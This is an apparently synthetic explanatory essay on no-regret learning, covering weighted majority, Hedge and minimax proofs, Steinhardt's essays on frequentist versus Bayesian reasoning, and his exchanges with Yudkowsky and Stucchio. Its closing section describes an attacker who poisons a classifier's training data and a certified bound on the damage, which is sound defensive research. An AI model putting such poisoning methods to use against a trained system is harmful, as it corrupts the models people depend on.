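# No-regret learning as a guide to acting without distributional assumptions

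## How combining expert advice guarantees small regret

No-regret learning is a family of methods for making the same kind of decision repeatedly. Whatever sequence of events occurs, such a method does nearly as well in the long run as the best of a given set of fixed strategies, chosen in hindsight. Most of statistics starts from a distributional assumption, a claim about the probabilities that generate the data, such as that rounds are independent and alike. No-regret learning needs no such assumption, and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher and author of the blog Bounded Regret, has used this to argue that people can reason and act well without a probability model they trust. How widely that argument applies depends on exactly what the methods guarantee.

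### The expert-advice game

The standard setting is a repeated game. In each round, a number of experts give their advice, the learner makes a choice, the outcome becomes known, and the learner and every expert receive a loss. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a choice turned out in that round. In yes-or-no prediction, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. An "expert" is any rule, model or adviser whose recommendation is available in every round, even an incompetent one such as the rule "always predict rain".

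After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert over the same rounds. The set of experts is called the comparison class, and average regret is regret divided by T. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) calls a method "no-regret" if its average regret tends to zero or below on every sequence. Average regret can be negative because a learner who switches between experts at the right times may have a lower total loss than any single expert.

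The learner aims for low regret rather than low loss because no method can guarantee a low loss on every sequence. A bound that holds against an adversary, who picks the data to hurt the learner, holds for every sequence. If the learner forecasts rain by a fixed rule, an adversary who knows the rule can make every forecast wrong. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) point out in *How to Use Expert Advice* that tossing a coin reduces the expected error rate to half, and that no method does better in the worst case. Low regret is more achievable because most sequences that look random to the learner also look random to the experts. The hard cases are sequences with a pattern that one expert exploits, because the learner must quickly notice that this expert is doing well and match it.

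An obvious way to combine expert advice is to follow the leader, which means copying whichever expert has the smallest total loss so far. This sometimes works, as in Orabona's opening example, a game of guessing numbers between 0 and 1 with squared error as the loss. The leader here is the average of the past numbers, which moves less and less as the game goes on. A learner who always guesses it has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T on any sequence of T numbers.

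With a handful of separate experts, though, the leader can change abruptly. Suppose one of two experts fails on odd rounds and the other on even rounds, with a small initial loss to break the tie. The expert with the smaller total loss is then always the one about to fail, so a learner that follows the leader loses every round, while each expert loses only every second round. In an experiment of this kind in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), the regret of following the leader climbed to around 500. A safer learner shifts weight between experts gradually and keeps some on those that are behind.

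### Weighted majority

Suppose first that one expert never errs. The learner can follow the majority vote of the remaining experts and drop each one that makes a mistake. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong and are dropped, so with n experts the learner makes at most log₂ n mistakes, or four with 16 experts. This method, called the Halving Algorithm, fails once every expert has erred, because none are left to vote. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) fixes this by reducing the weight of an expert's vote after each mistake instead of dropping the expert.

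*Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) presents a version in which every expert starts with weight 1. The learner adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. Once the outcome is known, the learner halves the weight of each expert that was wrong. In the three rounds below, four experts forecast a share price, with A, B and C saying "up" every day and D saying "down".

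| Round | Weights of A, B, C, D | Weight for up / down | Learner | Outcome | New weights | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 / 1 | up | down | ½, ½, ½, 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | ½, ½, ½, 1 | 1.5 / 1 | up | down | ¼, ¼, ¼, 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | ¼, ¼, ¼, 1 | 0.75 / 1 | down | up | ¼, ¼, ¼, ½ | 1.25 |

By round 3, expert D has more weight than its three opponents combined, so the learner follows D just when D is wrong. An adversary would arrange this kind of failure. But each of the learner's mistakes has also removed a good part of the total weight, which limits the learner's losses.

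Let M be the learner's mistakes, m the best expert's mistakes and W the total weight, which starts at n. When the learner errs, the experts who were wrong hold at least half of W. Their weights halve, so W falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes, therefore,

W ≤ n (3/4)^M.

The best expert has had its weight halved m times, and W includes that weight, so

W ≥ (1/2)^m.

Putting the two together gives (1/2)^m ≤ n (3/4)^M. Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging,

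M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n).

The argument requires no assumptions about how the outcomes arise or how the experts relate to one another. If there are 16 experts and the best of them makes 10 mistakes, the learner makes at most 2.41 × 14, or about 34. Over a thousand days, that is a good record for a learner who didn't know at the start which experts to trust.

It is still not a no-regret guarantee, because the bound multiplies the best expert's mistakes by 2.41. If the best expert errs on 30% of days, the bound allows the learner to err on 72% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. No deterministic learner can remove all of this excess. If one expert always says "up" and another always says "down", the adversary can make the learner wrong in all T rounds. One of the two experts is wrong in at most half of those rounds, so the regret is at least T/2.

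### Randomising the vote

The remedy is to treat the weights as probabilities. If three quarters of the weight is behind "up", the learner says "up" with probability 3/4. In the three rounds above, the chances of a mistake would have been 0.75, 0.6 and 0.57, for a total of 1.9 expected mistakes instead of 3. The gain is largest when the vote is nearly even. The deterministic learner can then be certain to err even though only about a quarter of the weight is removed, whereas the randomised learner errs about half the time.

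The proof again follows the total weight. Let F be the share of the weight that is on wrong experts in a given round. The learner errs with probability F, so its expected number of mistakes, E[M], is the sum of the F's over all rounds. In each round W shrinks by the factor 1 − F/2, which is at most exp(−F/2). The final weight is therefore at most n exp(−E[M]/2), and it is still at least (1/2)^m. Taking natural logarithms,

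E[M] ≤ 2m ln 2 + 2 ln n ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

For 16 experts and 10 mistakes by the best, this comes to 13.9 + 5.5, or about 19 expected mistakes, against 34 before. (Whether randomising really helps is a matter of dispute: Yudkowsky's post *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* objects that the improvement vanishes if the adversary holds a copy of the random draws.)

Halving was an arbitrary choice of penalty. If the learner multiplies the weight of a mistaken expert by some other factor β below 1, the same steps give

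E[M] ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β).

With β = 3/4 the bound is 1.15m + 4 ln n. For the 16 experts with m = 10, the milder penalty gives a slightly worse bound, 22.6. With m = 100 it gives 126, compared with 144 for halving the weights. A mild penalty makes the learner slower to find the good expert, so it helps only in a long game. As β approaches 1, so does the multiplier on m, which makes a true no-regret guarantee possible.

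Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the weights are also the Bayesian posterior probabilities of someone who believes that one expert, drawn at random, generated the whole sequence with some noise. For a penalty of one half, the noise makes each of that expert's yes-or-no predictions wrong with probability 1/3. The regret bounds hold even if this belief is false. Someone who held it would predict differently, however, by always choosing the likelier answer, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that this performs poorly in the worst case.

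### Hedge

Many decisions have outcomes that are better or worse by degrees. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) extended the method to any loss between 0 and 1 and called the result Hedge. Their example is a gambler who lets his friends bet for him. He wagers a fixed sum on every race and divides it among the friends according to how well they have done so far. His loss is then the weighted average of theirs, without his choosing anyone at random. A learner who has to pick one expert can draw it at random in the same proportions, and the expected loss is the same weighted average.

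Under Hedge the weight of an expert is

exp(−η × past loss),

and its share is this weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The number η, the learning rate, sets how fast trust moves. In yes-or-no prediction, η = ln 2 gives back the halving rule.

The proof in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, has the same two halves as before. Write L for the learner's total loss, L* for the best expert's, and W for the total weight, which starts at n. At the end W is at least the best expert's own weight, exp(−ηL*), and so

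ln(final W / n) ≥ −ηL* − ln n.

For the other half, look at a single round. The ratio of the new W to the old one is the average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts, with each expert counted by its share. A classical inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, covers averages of this form. If X is a random quantity between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of exp(−ηX) is at most −η times the average of X, plus η²/8. Here the average of X is just the learner's loss in that round. Adding up T rounds gives

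ln(final W / n) ≤ −ηL + η²T/8.

The two inequalities together yield

L − L* ≤ ln n / η + ηT/8.

The first term is the price of starting out ignorant, and it is high when η is small and the learner adjusts slowly. The second is the price of overreacting. They are equal at η = √(8 ln n / T), where the sum is at its smallest:

regret ≤ √(T ln n / 2).

Average regret is then at most √(ln n / 2T), which goes to zero as the game gets longer. The lemma makes the constant sharp. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses a more elementary inequality and gets a bound twice as large. Freund and Schapire also observe that the bound holds even if the adversary chooses the losses after seeing how the learner has divided its stake, since no step of the proof rules this out.

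The regret bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is 37 for 16 experts, 59 for a thousand and 83 for a million, so the learner loses on average at most 0.083 more per round than the best of a million experts. Adding mediocre experts to the pool therefore raises the bound only slightly, though the learner must still compute a weight for each one. Freund and Schapire also let the learner favour some experts from the start by giving them larger initial weights. If the initial weights sum to 1 and an expert starts with weight w, then ln(1/w) replaces ln n in the bound on regret against that expert.

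The best η depends on T, so a learner who does not know T can instead decrease η as the game proceeds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that setting η to √(8 ln n / t) in round t keeps regret to at most 2√(T ln n / 2) plus a small term that does not grow with T. This is about twice the bound for a learner who knows T. Keeping η constant does not work, because on the alternating losses that defeat follow-the-leader, Hedge with a constant η also accumulates regret in proportion to the number of rounds.

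Their book also gives a tighter bound for cases where the best expert's total loss, L*, is small. If the learner knows L* in advance and tunes η to it, the regret is at most √(2L* ln n) + ln n. With 16 experts, 1,000 rounds and an L* of 10, this bound is about 10, while the general bound is about 37. A learner that doesn't know L* can adjust η to the lowest total loss of any expert so far and achieve a bound within a constant factor of this one.

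### Why no method beats this rate

Could a cleverer method bring regret down to, say, the logarithm of T for every set of experts? Coin flips show that it could not. Let the outcome in each round be a fair coin toss, and let every expert guess by tossing a coin of its own. Any learner whatever then has an expected loss of T/2. So does each expert, but their totals scatter around T/2 with a standard deviation of √T/2, and the luckiest of n experts will end up about √(2 ln n) standard deviations below the middle. Its total is roughly

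T/2 − √(T ln n / 2),

and the learner's expected regret is about √(T ln n / 2). If that is the average over random sequences, some particular sequence must be at least as bad.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues made this sketch exact by showing that, as T and n grow, no algorithm can improve even the constant in front of the square root. For small n, the constant can be improved somewhat. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with two experts, one always predicting 0 and the other always 1, the best achievable regret is about 0.40√T. The Hedge bound in this case is 0.59√T.

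The best expert in this construction has no skill. Seldin explains that the competitor gets n tries at a lucky run, while the learner gets only one. Part of any regret measured in hindsight may come from such luck, and a learner facing pure noise can have a regret of √(T ln n / 2) without having done anything wrong.

### From Savage to the present

Orabona traces regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging an action by how far it falls short of the best action in the actual state of the world. John Milnor suggested the word "regret" the same year, but Savage thought it too "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games and gave a randomised method whose average regret approaches zero as the game is repeated. This central result came decades before machine learning researchers took it up.

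David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on games with vector payoffs is linked to expert advice because the learner's regrets against the n experts form a vector, which changes a little in each round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a learner who averages the advice with suitable weights never moves this vector in the direction in which a certain overall measure of regret rises fastest. This condition closely resembles one in the proof of Blackwell's theorem.

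Computer scientists came to the problem by counting mistakes. The Halving Algorithm goes back to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in 1972. Littlestone and Warmuth needed a way to combine several learning algorithms when nobody knows which will suit the data. Their original method cuts the algorithms' weights only in rounds where the combined vote is wrong, though the bounds also hold if it cuts them every round. Vladimir Vovk had published a closely related algorithm in 1990. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, who credit him, then worked out how to tune it and obtained the first precise bounds on regret. Freund and Schapire extended the method beyond yes-or-no prediction and adapted it to boosting, which builds one accurate prediction rule from many rough ones.

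Researchers are still studying the constants. *Operationalizing Stein's Method for Online Linear Optimization* (Zhang and Ramdas, 2026) considers a gambler who stakes an amount between −1 and 1 in each round and loses the stake times a number, also between −1 and 1, that the adversary picks. The two extreme stakes correspond to two experts, and staking nothing splits the weight evenly between them. A gambler who never bets cannot lose money but may have large regret. Minimizing the maximum regret keeps it to about 0.80√T (twice Cover's figure, because losses here span two units), but the gambler's total loss may then be as large.

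Zhang and Ramdas found the best possible tradeoff between these extremes. By their formula, a gambler who limits the total loss to 0.10√T must accept a maximum regret of about 1.36√T, ignoring terms of order log T. Unlike Cover's optimal method, their algorithm takes a fixed amount of computation per round.

All these guarantees assume that losses stay within known limits, that the learner sees every expert's loss in every round, that the losses do not react to the learner's choices, and that an adversary cannot foresee a randomising learner's draws. If the losses do react to the learner's choices, Hedge's inequality still holds, but it no longer compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by following another expert.

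## Steinhardt's use of the guarantee as a way of thinking

Between 2012 and 2014, Steinhardt wrote three essays that turned the performance bounds on the Hedge algorithm into an argument about reasoning in general. He was addressing people who believed that Bayesian probability is the only correct way to handle uncertainty. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives every hypothesis a probability before the data come in, and revises it by Bayes' theorem. Steinhardt answered that someone with no trustworthy prior can still choose a procedure and know something definite about how well it will do.

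The first essay, *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (October 2012), recommends Bayesian methods to anyone who has a good prior and is content with good average performance, and frequentist methods to anyone who lacks a prior or needs a guarantee. Steinhardt uses "frequentist" for more or less any method that isn't Bayesian. He illustrates the difference between the two approaches with a game about an unknown number between 1 and N. The player either abstains and scores 0, or names a number in that range, losing 1 if it is the unknown number and winning 1 otherwise. A player who prepares for the worst abstains. A Bayesian who thinks all the numbers equally likely names one and expects to win (N − 2)/N, or 0.98 if N is 100.

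A player who draws their number at random also expects 0.98, whatever the unknown number is, without needing a prior. Steinhardt left this option out to keep the example simple, and without it caution looks foolish. Randomising became central to the later dispute.

### A billion advisers

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt (2014) no longer tried to treat the Bayesian and frequentist schools evenly, and attacked eleven "myths" about them. The myth he most wanted readers to see through is that frequentist methods must assume a correct model, or independent and identically distributed data. His counterexample is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but hears recommendations from n advisers before betting on each race. Even if the advisers copy one another and the races are rigged, the bettor can come within ε of the best adviser's average result after roughly log(n)/ε²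 races.

Steinhardt says that with a billion advisers, and costs and payoffs of at most one dollar per race, it takes 28/ε² races to come within ε dollars of the best adviser on average. Getting within ten cents would take 2,800 races, or nearly eight years at one race a day. The essay does not derive the 28. The Hedge bound gives about 10/ε² if the possible outcomes of a bet span one dollar, and 41/ε² if they span two, from losing a dollar to winning one. His figure falls between these, so it has the right order of magnitude. He adds that the 28 drops to 4.5 if the best adviser's results have an average variance of only 0.1.

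Steinhardt acknowledges that such a strong result is possible because the bettor promises only to do about as well as the best adviser, which is a poor standard if all billion are guessing. He therefore advises including every idea that might be reasonable, since a long list weakens the guarantee only slightly, and using the algorithm to identify which was best.

### Every computer program as an adviser

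A Bayesian may reply that any finite list is too short. Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method, considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Steinhardt claims to match it without a prior. He numbers all Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computer programs, and charges machine i a penalty of log(i²). The learner's average regret against that machine after T rounds is then at most √(penalty/T). Machines with descriptions of up to k bits are among roughly the first 2^k, so their penalty is at most

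log((2^k)²) = k log 4,

and about k/ε² rounds are enough to come within ε of the best of them. For programs of 1,000 bits and an ε of 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 rounds.

This again uses unequal starting weights. If machine i starts with a weight proportional to 1/i², the weights have a finite sum, and the ln(1/w) that replaces ln n in the Hedge bound is ln(i²) plus about a half. The guarantee holds even if the data are not computable. However, nobody could run this method or Solomonoff induction, because both would have to consult infinitely many programs, some of which never halt.

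Hedge and Bayesian updating coincide under log loss, where an expert's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With a learning rate of 1, Hedge's weight exp(−past loss) is then the product of those probabilities, which is the likelihood in Bayes' theorem. Steinhardt therefore describes ordinary Bayesian updating as the special case of log loss, and says that other losses require other updates.

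In this special case the guarantee is also stronger. A Bayesian average of n experts gives the actual sequence at least 1/n of the probability that the best expert gave it, so its total log loss is at most ln n higher, however long the game lasts. For a billion experts, that is 20.7. Kakade and Ng's *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms* (2004) proves similar bounds for several standard Bayesian methods, including Gaussian linear regression. These bounds hold on adversarial data and do not require the model to be correct, so a Bayesian can have a regret guarantee even with a wrong prior.

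### Two contracts

Steinhardt bases his broader case on comparing what each school assumes with what it guarantees. The frequentist contract, as he writes it, is that if at least one model on the list has error at most E, the method will have error at most E + ε. The Bayesian contract is that if the data came from the prior, the method will do at least as well as any other. The Bayesian guarantee is stronger, but he thinks its condition very rarely holds. Because Bayesian methods often work anyway, he infers that they must depend on some other, unstated assumption.

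The frequentist condition can fail too, but the learner does not have to know E in advance, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the best model gets worse. The learner can also check the condition afterwards by adding up each model's losses, whereas it is hard to test whether a prior generated the data.

Steinhardt's *The Power of Noise* (June 2014) applies the same thinking to software. Programmers build large systems out of components, each with a contract specifying which inputs it accepts and what it does with them. If a component works only when its inputs follow a certain probability distribution, no single input can show whether that condition holds, and the component is useless wherever the inputs are distributed differently. The condition also spreads to other components. If program B calls program C, a condition on C's inputs usually becomes a condition on B's inputs too. A component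 with a worst-case guarantee avoids these problems because it works whatever the distribution of its inputs.

One commenter objected that no real software requires a particular input distribution. Steinhardt replied that this was his point, because engineers already avoid designs of that kind. The sorting algorithm quicksort, for example, is fast on average over all orderings of a list but slow on some of them, and a version that makes some of its choices at random has no ordering on which it is reliably slow. Steinhardt carried the idea into his research, and one aim listed on his Stanford page is contracts for machine-learning models that hold across many input distributions.

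### The argument as a heuristic

The following steps are reconstructed from Steinhardt's essays and from how the algorithms work, since he never wrote his view down as a procedure.

1. List the candidate rules before the outcomes are known, and include any that might be reasonable.
2. Score every candidate in every round, including those you did not follow.
3. Shift weight gradually towards the candidates with the lowest total loss.
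4. Keep hedging, so that a candidate that is behind can recover and an opponent cannot exploit your commitment to the leader.
5. Judge yourself by the gap between your results and those of the best candidate.

A commenter on the 2014 essay gave a small example of the benefit of hedging. Horses A and B win alternately. One expert always backs A and the other always backs B, so each is right 50% of the time. A learner who follows the leading expert, and tosses a coin when they are tied, is right in half of the odd-numbered races. After each odd-numbered race, the expert who backs A is ahead, so the learner backs A in the next race and B wins. Overall, the learner is right 25% of the time.

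Now suppose the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. In the odd-numbered races the weights are equal, so the chance of success is 1/2. In the even-numbered races B's backer has half the weight of A's backer, so the chance is 1/3. The average is 41.7%. Multiplying the weight by 0.9 instead of halving it raises the average to 48.7%.

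Another commenter pointed out that a monkey choosing between the experts at random would win 50% of the races, which is better than both learners. A learner whose list included the rule "back the horse that lost last time" would soon win nearly every race. In this example, a better list would help far more than better weighting. The example also doesn't count against Bayesians in general, although the commenter called the learner who follows the leader "the Bayesian". A Bayesian who gave alternation a reasonable prior probability would learn the pattern just as quickly.

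### The dispute over randomness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum LessWrong, attacked the use of randomness in these algorithms in a 2008 post. Suppose 70% of the cards in a well-shuffled deck are blue and the rest are red. Always guessing blue is right 70% of the time, while guessing blue with probability 0.7 and red otherwise is right only 58% of the time. Randomised weighted majority chooses much like the second strategy, but its proven bound on mistakes is lower than that of the deterministic version. Yudkowsky looked for a hidden problem with this result.

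Yudkowsky concludes that the improved bound comes from an arbitrary rule that lets the adversary know the learner's algorithm but not its random bits, rather than from better prediction. If a quantum device produced a string of random bits and gave one copy to the learner and another to the adversary, the learner's predictions would be the same, but the improved bound would no longer hold. He predicts that the deterministic version will do better on real problems, where the environment is seldom an adversary that knows the learner's algorithm, provided that some of the experts beat chance.

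He also objects to comparing methods by their upper bounds. A proof that method X makes at most 1,000 errors and Y at most 100 does not show that Y is better. Someone may prove tomorrow that X makes at most 90, and in practice both may make 8. The logic is correct, but for expert advice there is also a lower bound of T/2 on the regret of any deterministic learner, so randomising does improve the worst case. The remaining question is whether the worst case deserves so much attention.

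Steinhardt answered in the comments on his 2012 essay that the rule about random bits is a fair simplification of real situations, because people can keep a source of random numbers private, while it is much harder to be sure that nobody can predict the rest of their behaviour. In *The Power of Noise* he adds that the opponent need not be a superintelligence. Someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a better player can stop losing on average by choosing at random. Yudkowsky had already accepted randomising against a smarter opponent who knows your method, so on this example they differ mainly about how common such opponents are.

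Some of Steinhardt's examples have no opponent. An owner values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. If the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the item, each gains $50 in expectation. In a medical or social trial, random assignment protects against group differences that the researchers did not think to measure. Steinhardt concedes that if the distribution of the environment is known, some deterministic strategy is always at least as good as a random one, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. He objects that researchers would have to pretend to know a distribution, when they are running the trial because they know so little.

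Steinhardt also argued from complexity theory that if randomness were plainly useless, it should be easy to prove that P = BPP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in a reasonable time, and BPP those that a randomised algorithm can solve in a reasonable time with a negligible chance of error on every input. In 2014, whether they were equal was a long-standing open problem, although most experts believed they were. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in "The Mathocalypse", reported that OpenAI had proved L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. That does not by itself decide whether P = BPP. Neither result would settle how to play against an opponent who predicts you, because prediction can make you lose at rock-paper-scissors but cannot make a correct answer wrong.

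### Whether a working method needs a Bayesian explanation

Yudkowsky's reply to *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* went to the foundations. For him Bayesianism is the background theory of knowledge and not a set of algorithms. When a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why it does. To change his mind, someone would have to refute four results and offer an alternative that survives the same scrutiny:

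- Dutch book arguments show that a person whose betting odds violate the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose.
- Cox's theorem derives those laws from conditions on consistent degrees of belief.
- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone with consistent preferences between gambles acts as if maximising expected utility.
- The complete class theorem says, roughly, that for any non-Bayesian decision rule there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well in every possible world.

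Steinhardt had already discussed two of these, Dutch books and the complete class theorem, in the essay. He compares worrying about Dutch books to stopping a trader who is about to run profitable code and insisting on a check that no subset of the trades loses money. He would rather match reality than be perfectly consistent. The complete class theorem does not specify which Bayesian rule to use, and many of them are terrible. Minimax, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, at least selects a particular rule.

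Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a method that permits Dutch books must give some wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior, so it cannot be the right principle. He also thought usefulness was not enough, since neural networks are useful and nobody considers them a theory of knowledge.

They also argued over the problem of recovering a hidden vector with a million coordinates, all but 100 of them zero, from 10,000 measurements. Steinhardt said that a standard frequentist method solves this easily, while Bayesian methods are computationally difficult. Yudkowsky answered that the frequentist method may just be an efficient way to find the solution a Bayesian would rate most probable.

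In much of this exchange, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt were addressing different questions. Yudkowsky was describing an ideal for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, while Steinhardt wanted to know which procedure to run. Hedge gives Steinhardt a procedure, and its weights have a Bayesian interpretation, which provides part of the explanation Yudkowsky wants. But the regret bound does not depend on the belief behind that interpretation, and the belief gives no reason to randomise.

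Two participants in a 2023 dialogue, *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, reached a similar position. One credited Steinhardt with the argument that algorithms for learning by trial and error are a great frequentist achievement. In a joint statement, they praised frequentism for describing algorithms that people can run, and said that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited. They still disagreed about whether a rational reasoner with unlimited computing power would need beliefs that no probability distribution can express.

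### Game theory or statistics

Chris Stucchio raised a different objection on his blog soon after the 2014 essay appeared. He discussed the adversarial bandit, a game in which a gambler chooses among slot machines while an all-knowing god sets the payouts to maximise the gambler's regret. It is harder than the related horse-betting problem because the gambler sees only the chosen machine's payout. Stucchio argued that the problem belongs to game theory and cannot count as a success for either Bayesian or frequentist statistics, because it contains no probability distribution to estimate. If everything that is not Bayesian were frequentist, he wrote, solving the wave equation would be frequentist too.

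Steinhardt had admitted in the essay that the label was a simplification. He defended it in the comments, arguing that a strict Bayesian would reject all these methods anyway. Stucchio is right about the label, but the guarantee holds regardless of it.

Stucchio's other point, that the world is usually indifferent rather than hostile, matters more in practice. People stop clicking on advertisements for a toy because it has gone out of fashion, not to spite the advertiser. He argues that it then makes sense to describe the changes with a probability distribution and act on it. The guarantee still holds in an indifferent world, since it covers every sequence, but a learner who guards against an enemy may give up gains that even a rough model of changing fashions would have brought.

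### Later writing

Steinhardt now writes a blog called Bounded Regret. It had that name by January 2022, when he published *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, a post about predicting how machine-learning systems will behave. His LessWrong posts from April 2022 to March 2025 are mainly about AI and forecasting, and none has a title about the dispute with the Bayesians. In a LessWrong comment, after AI had progressed faster than forecasters expected, he suggested relying less on one's own detailed models and more on general rates of technological progress, because those models had mostly turned out wrong.

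## How small regret gives protection against a worst case

A regret bound by itself guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the best expert, which may be poor. But in a game with a fixed table of losses, the same bound limits how much the learner can lose, whatever the opponent does. Steinhardt had argued in his essays that software components should carry worst-case guarantees, and he later used this fact to calculate how much harm an attacker can do by adding false examples to training data.

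### From regret to minimax

In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner picks a row of a table, the opponent picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the learner's loss and the opponent's gain. Both may randomise. Let ℓ(p, q) be the learner's expected loss when it draws a row with probabilities p and the opponent draws a column with probabilities q. The minimax strategy is the p with the lowest worst-case loss. Game theorists call that loss the value of the game:

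v = min_p max_q ℓ(p, q).

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) shows how a no-regret learner can find such a strategy by treating each row as an expert. In round t, the learner plays p_t, and the opponent replies with the q_t that maximizes the learner's loss. After T rounds, let p̄ and q̄ be the two players' average strategies and Δ the bound on the learner's average regret. The worst-case loss of p̄ then satisfies the following chain of inequalities.

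| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| max_q ℓ(p̄, q) ≤ (1/T) Σ max_q ℓ(p_t, q) | A fresh reply to each p_t does at least as much harm as one fixed reply to all of them |
| = (1/T) Σ ℓ(p_t, q_t) | The opponent always picks the most harmful reply |
| ≤ min_p ℓ(p, q̄) + Δ | Over the T rounds, a fixed row loses on average what it would lose against q̄, and the learner is within Δ of the best row |
| ≤ v + Δ | Against q̄ the learner could play the minimax strategy, which never loses more than v |

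So p̄ loses at most v + Δ against any opponent. For Hedge with n rows, Δ is √(ln n / (2T)). Since Δ shrinks to zero as T grows, the chain also proves John von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which announcing a mixed strategy first does not put a player at a disadvantage.

As an example, suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. The front door leads to some cash, and the back door to jewels worth twice as much. The guard's losses are:

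| | Thief at front | Thief at back |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at front | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at back | ½ | 0 |

A guard who always watches the back can lose ½ every night, and one who always watches the front can lose 1. The minimax strategy is to watch the front with probability 1/3, which loses 1/3 on average whichever door the thief tries. A guard who doesn't know this strategy can use Hedge, with a penalty that halves a door's weight after a loss of ½ and quarters it after a loss of 1. The thief knows the guard's probabilities each night and chooses the more profitable door.

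| Night | Weights of front, back | Chance guard is at front | Expected loss if thief tries front / back | Thief's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 | back |
| 2 | ¼, 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.20 | front |
| 3 | ¼, ½ | 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.33 | front (a tie) |

After the third night the weights are equal again, and the cycle repeats. The guard loses 0.411 a night on average, while watching either door every night would have lost 0.333, so average regret is 0.078. The averaged strategy, which watches the front with probability 0.344, loses at most 0.344 a night, 0.011 above the value of the game. With a penalty this harsh, average regret stays at 0.078 however long the game lasts. If η is tuned to the length of the game, average regret falls to 0.01 after about 3,500 nights.

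The chain's guarantee covers the guard's average strategy but not each night's strategy, since the guard's choice on the first night could lose 0.50. The chain also gives the thief a guarantee. On average the thief tries the back door one night in three, and against that the guard loses 1/3 at either door, so the thief's record proves that no guard can do better than 1/3. The learner is compared only with single rows, but Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, explains that this is enough for the proof because some single row does as well as any mixture once the opponent's average behaviour is fixed.

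As before, the opponent cannot foresee the learner's random draws and can inflict only the losses in the table. But it reacts to the learner in every round, so the proof needs a regret bound that holds for adversarially chosen costs. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes this property as crucial.

Linear programming can also compute a minimax strategy, if the table is known and not too large. Freund and Schapire note that their learner needs to see only what each row would have lost in each round. It also does better against a weak opponent, because it does nearly as well as the best row against the opponent's actual play. The opponent doesn't have to find the most harmful reply every time, either. Orabona shows that if both players use no-regret methods, the gap between their two guarantees is at most the sum of their regrets divided by T.

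### Poisoned training data

If a company trains a spam filter on messages its users report, an attacker can corrupt the filter by choosing what to report. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how much damage such an attacker could do at most. Earlier researchers had usually tested a defence against particular attacks, so a cleverer attack might still have succeeded.

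The defender starts with n clean examples of two classes, and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence but cannot alter or delete clean examples. The defender discards outliers, such as examples too far from the centre of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest by minimising the total loss.

For a classifier with parameters θ, define

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter.

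For every θ, U(θ) is an upper bound on the damage. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so its total loss divided by n is at most U(θ). Losses are never negative, so the trained classifier's average loss on the clean examples alone is also at most U(θ).

To find a low ceiling, Steinhardt and colleagues simulate a game of εn rounds. In each round, the program finds the example with the largest loss under the current θ among those that pass the filter, and adds it to a list. The learner then adjusts θ in the direction that most reduces its loss on the clean data and the new example. The lowest U(θ) in any round is the ceiling, U*. The list contains εn examples, so an attacker could use it. The total loss after training on the clean data plus this list, divided by n, is a floor on the loss the worst attack can cause.

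Proposition 1 of the paper bounds the distance between the two:

ceiling − floor ≤ Regret(εn) / (εn).

The proof follows the same steps as the argument for games. Because the program always picks the worst example, the learner's loss in each round is U(θ), and the lowest of these values is at most their average. The best fixed θ in hindsight is the classifier that training on the clean data plus the list would produce, and its average loss over the rounds is the floor. The learner's average loss exceeds the floor by at most the average regret. If regret grows like √T, quadrupling the number of poisoned examples halves the bound on the gap.

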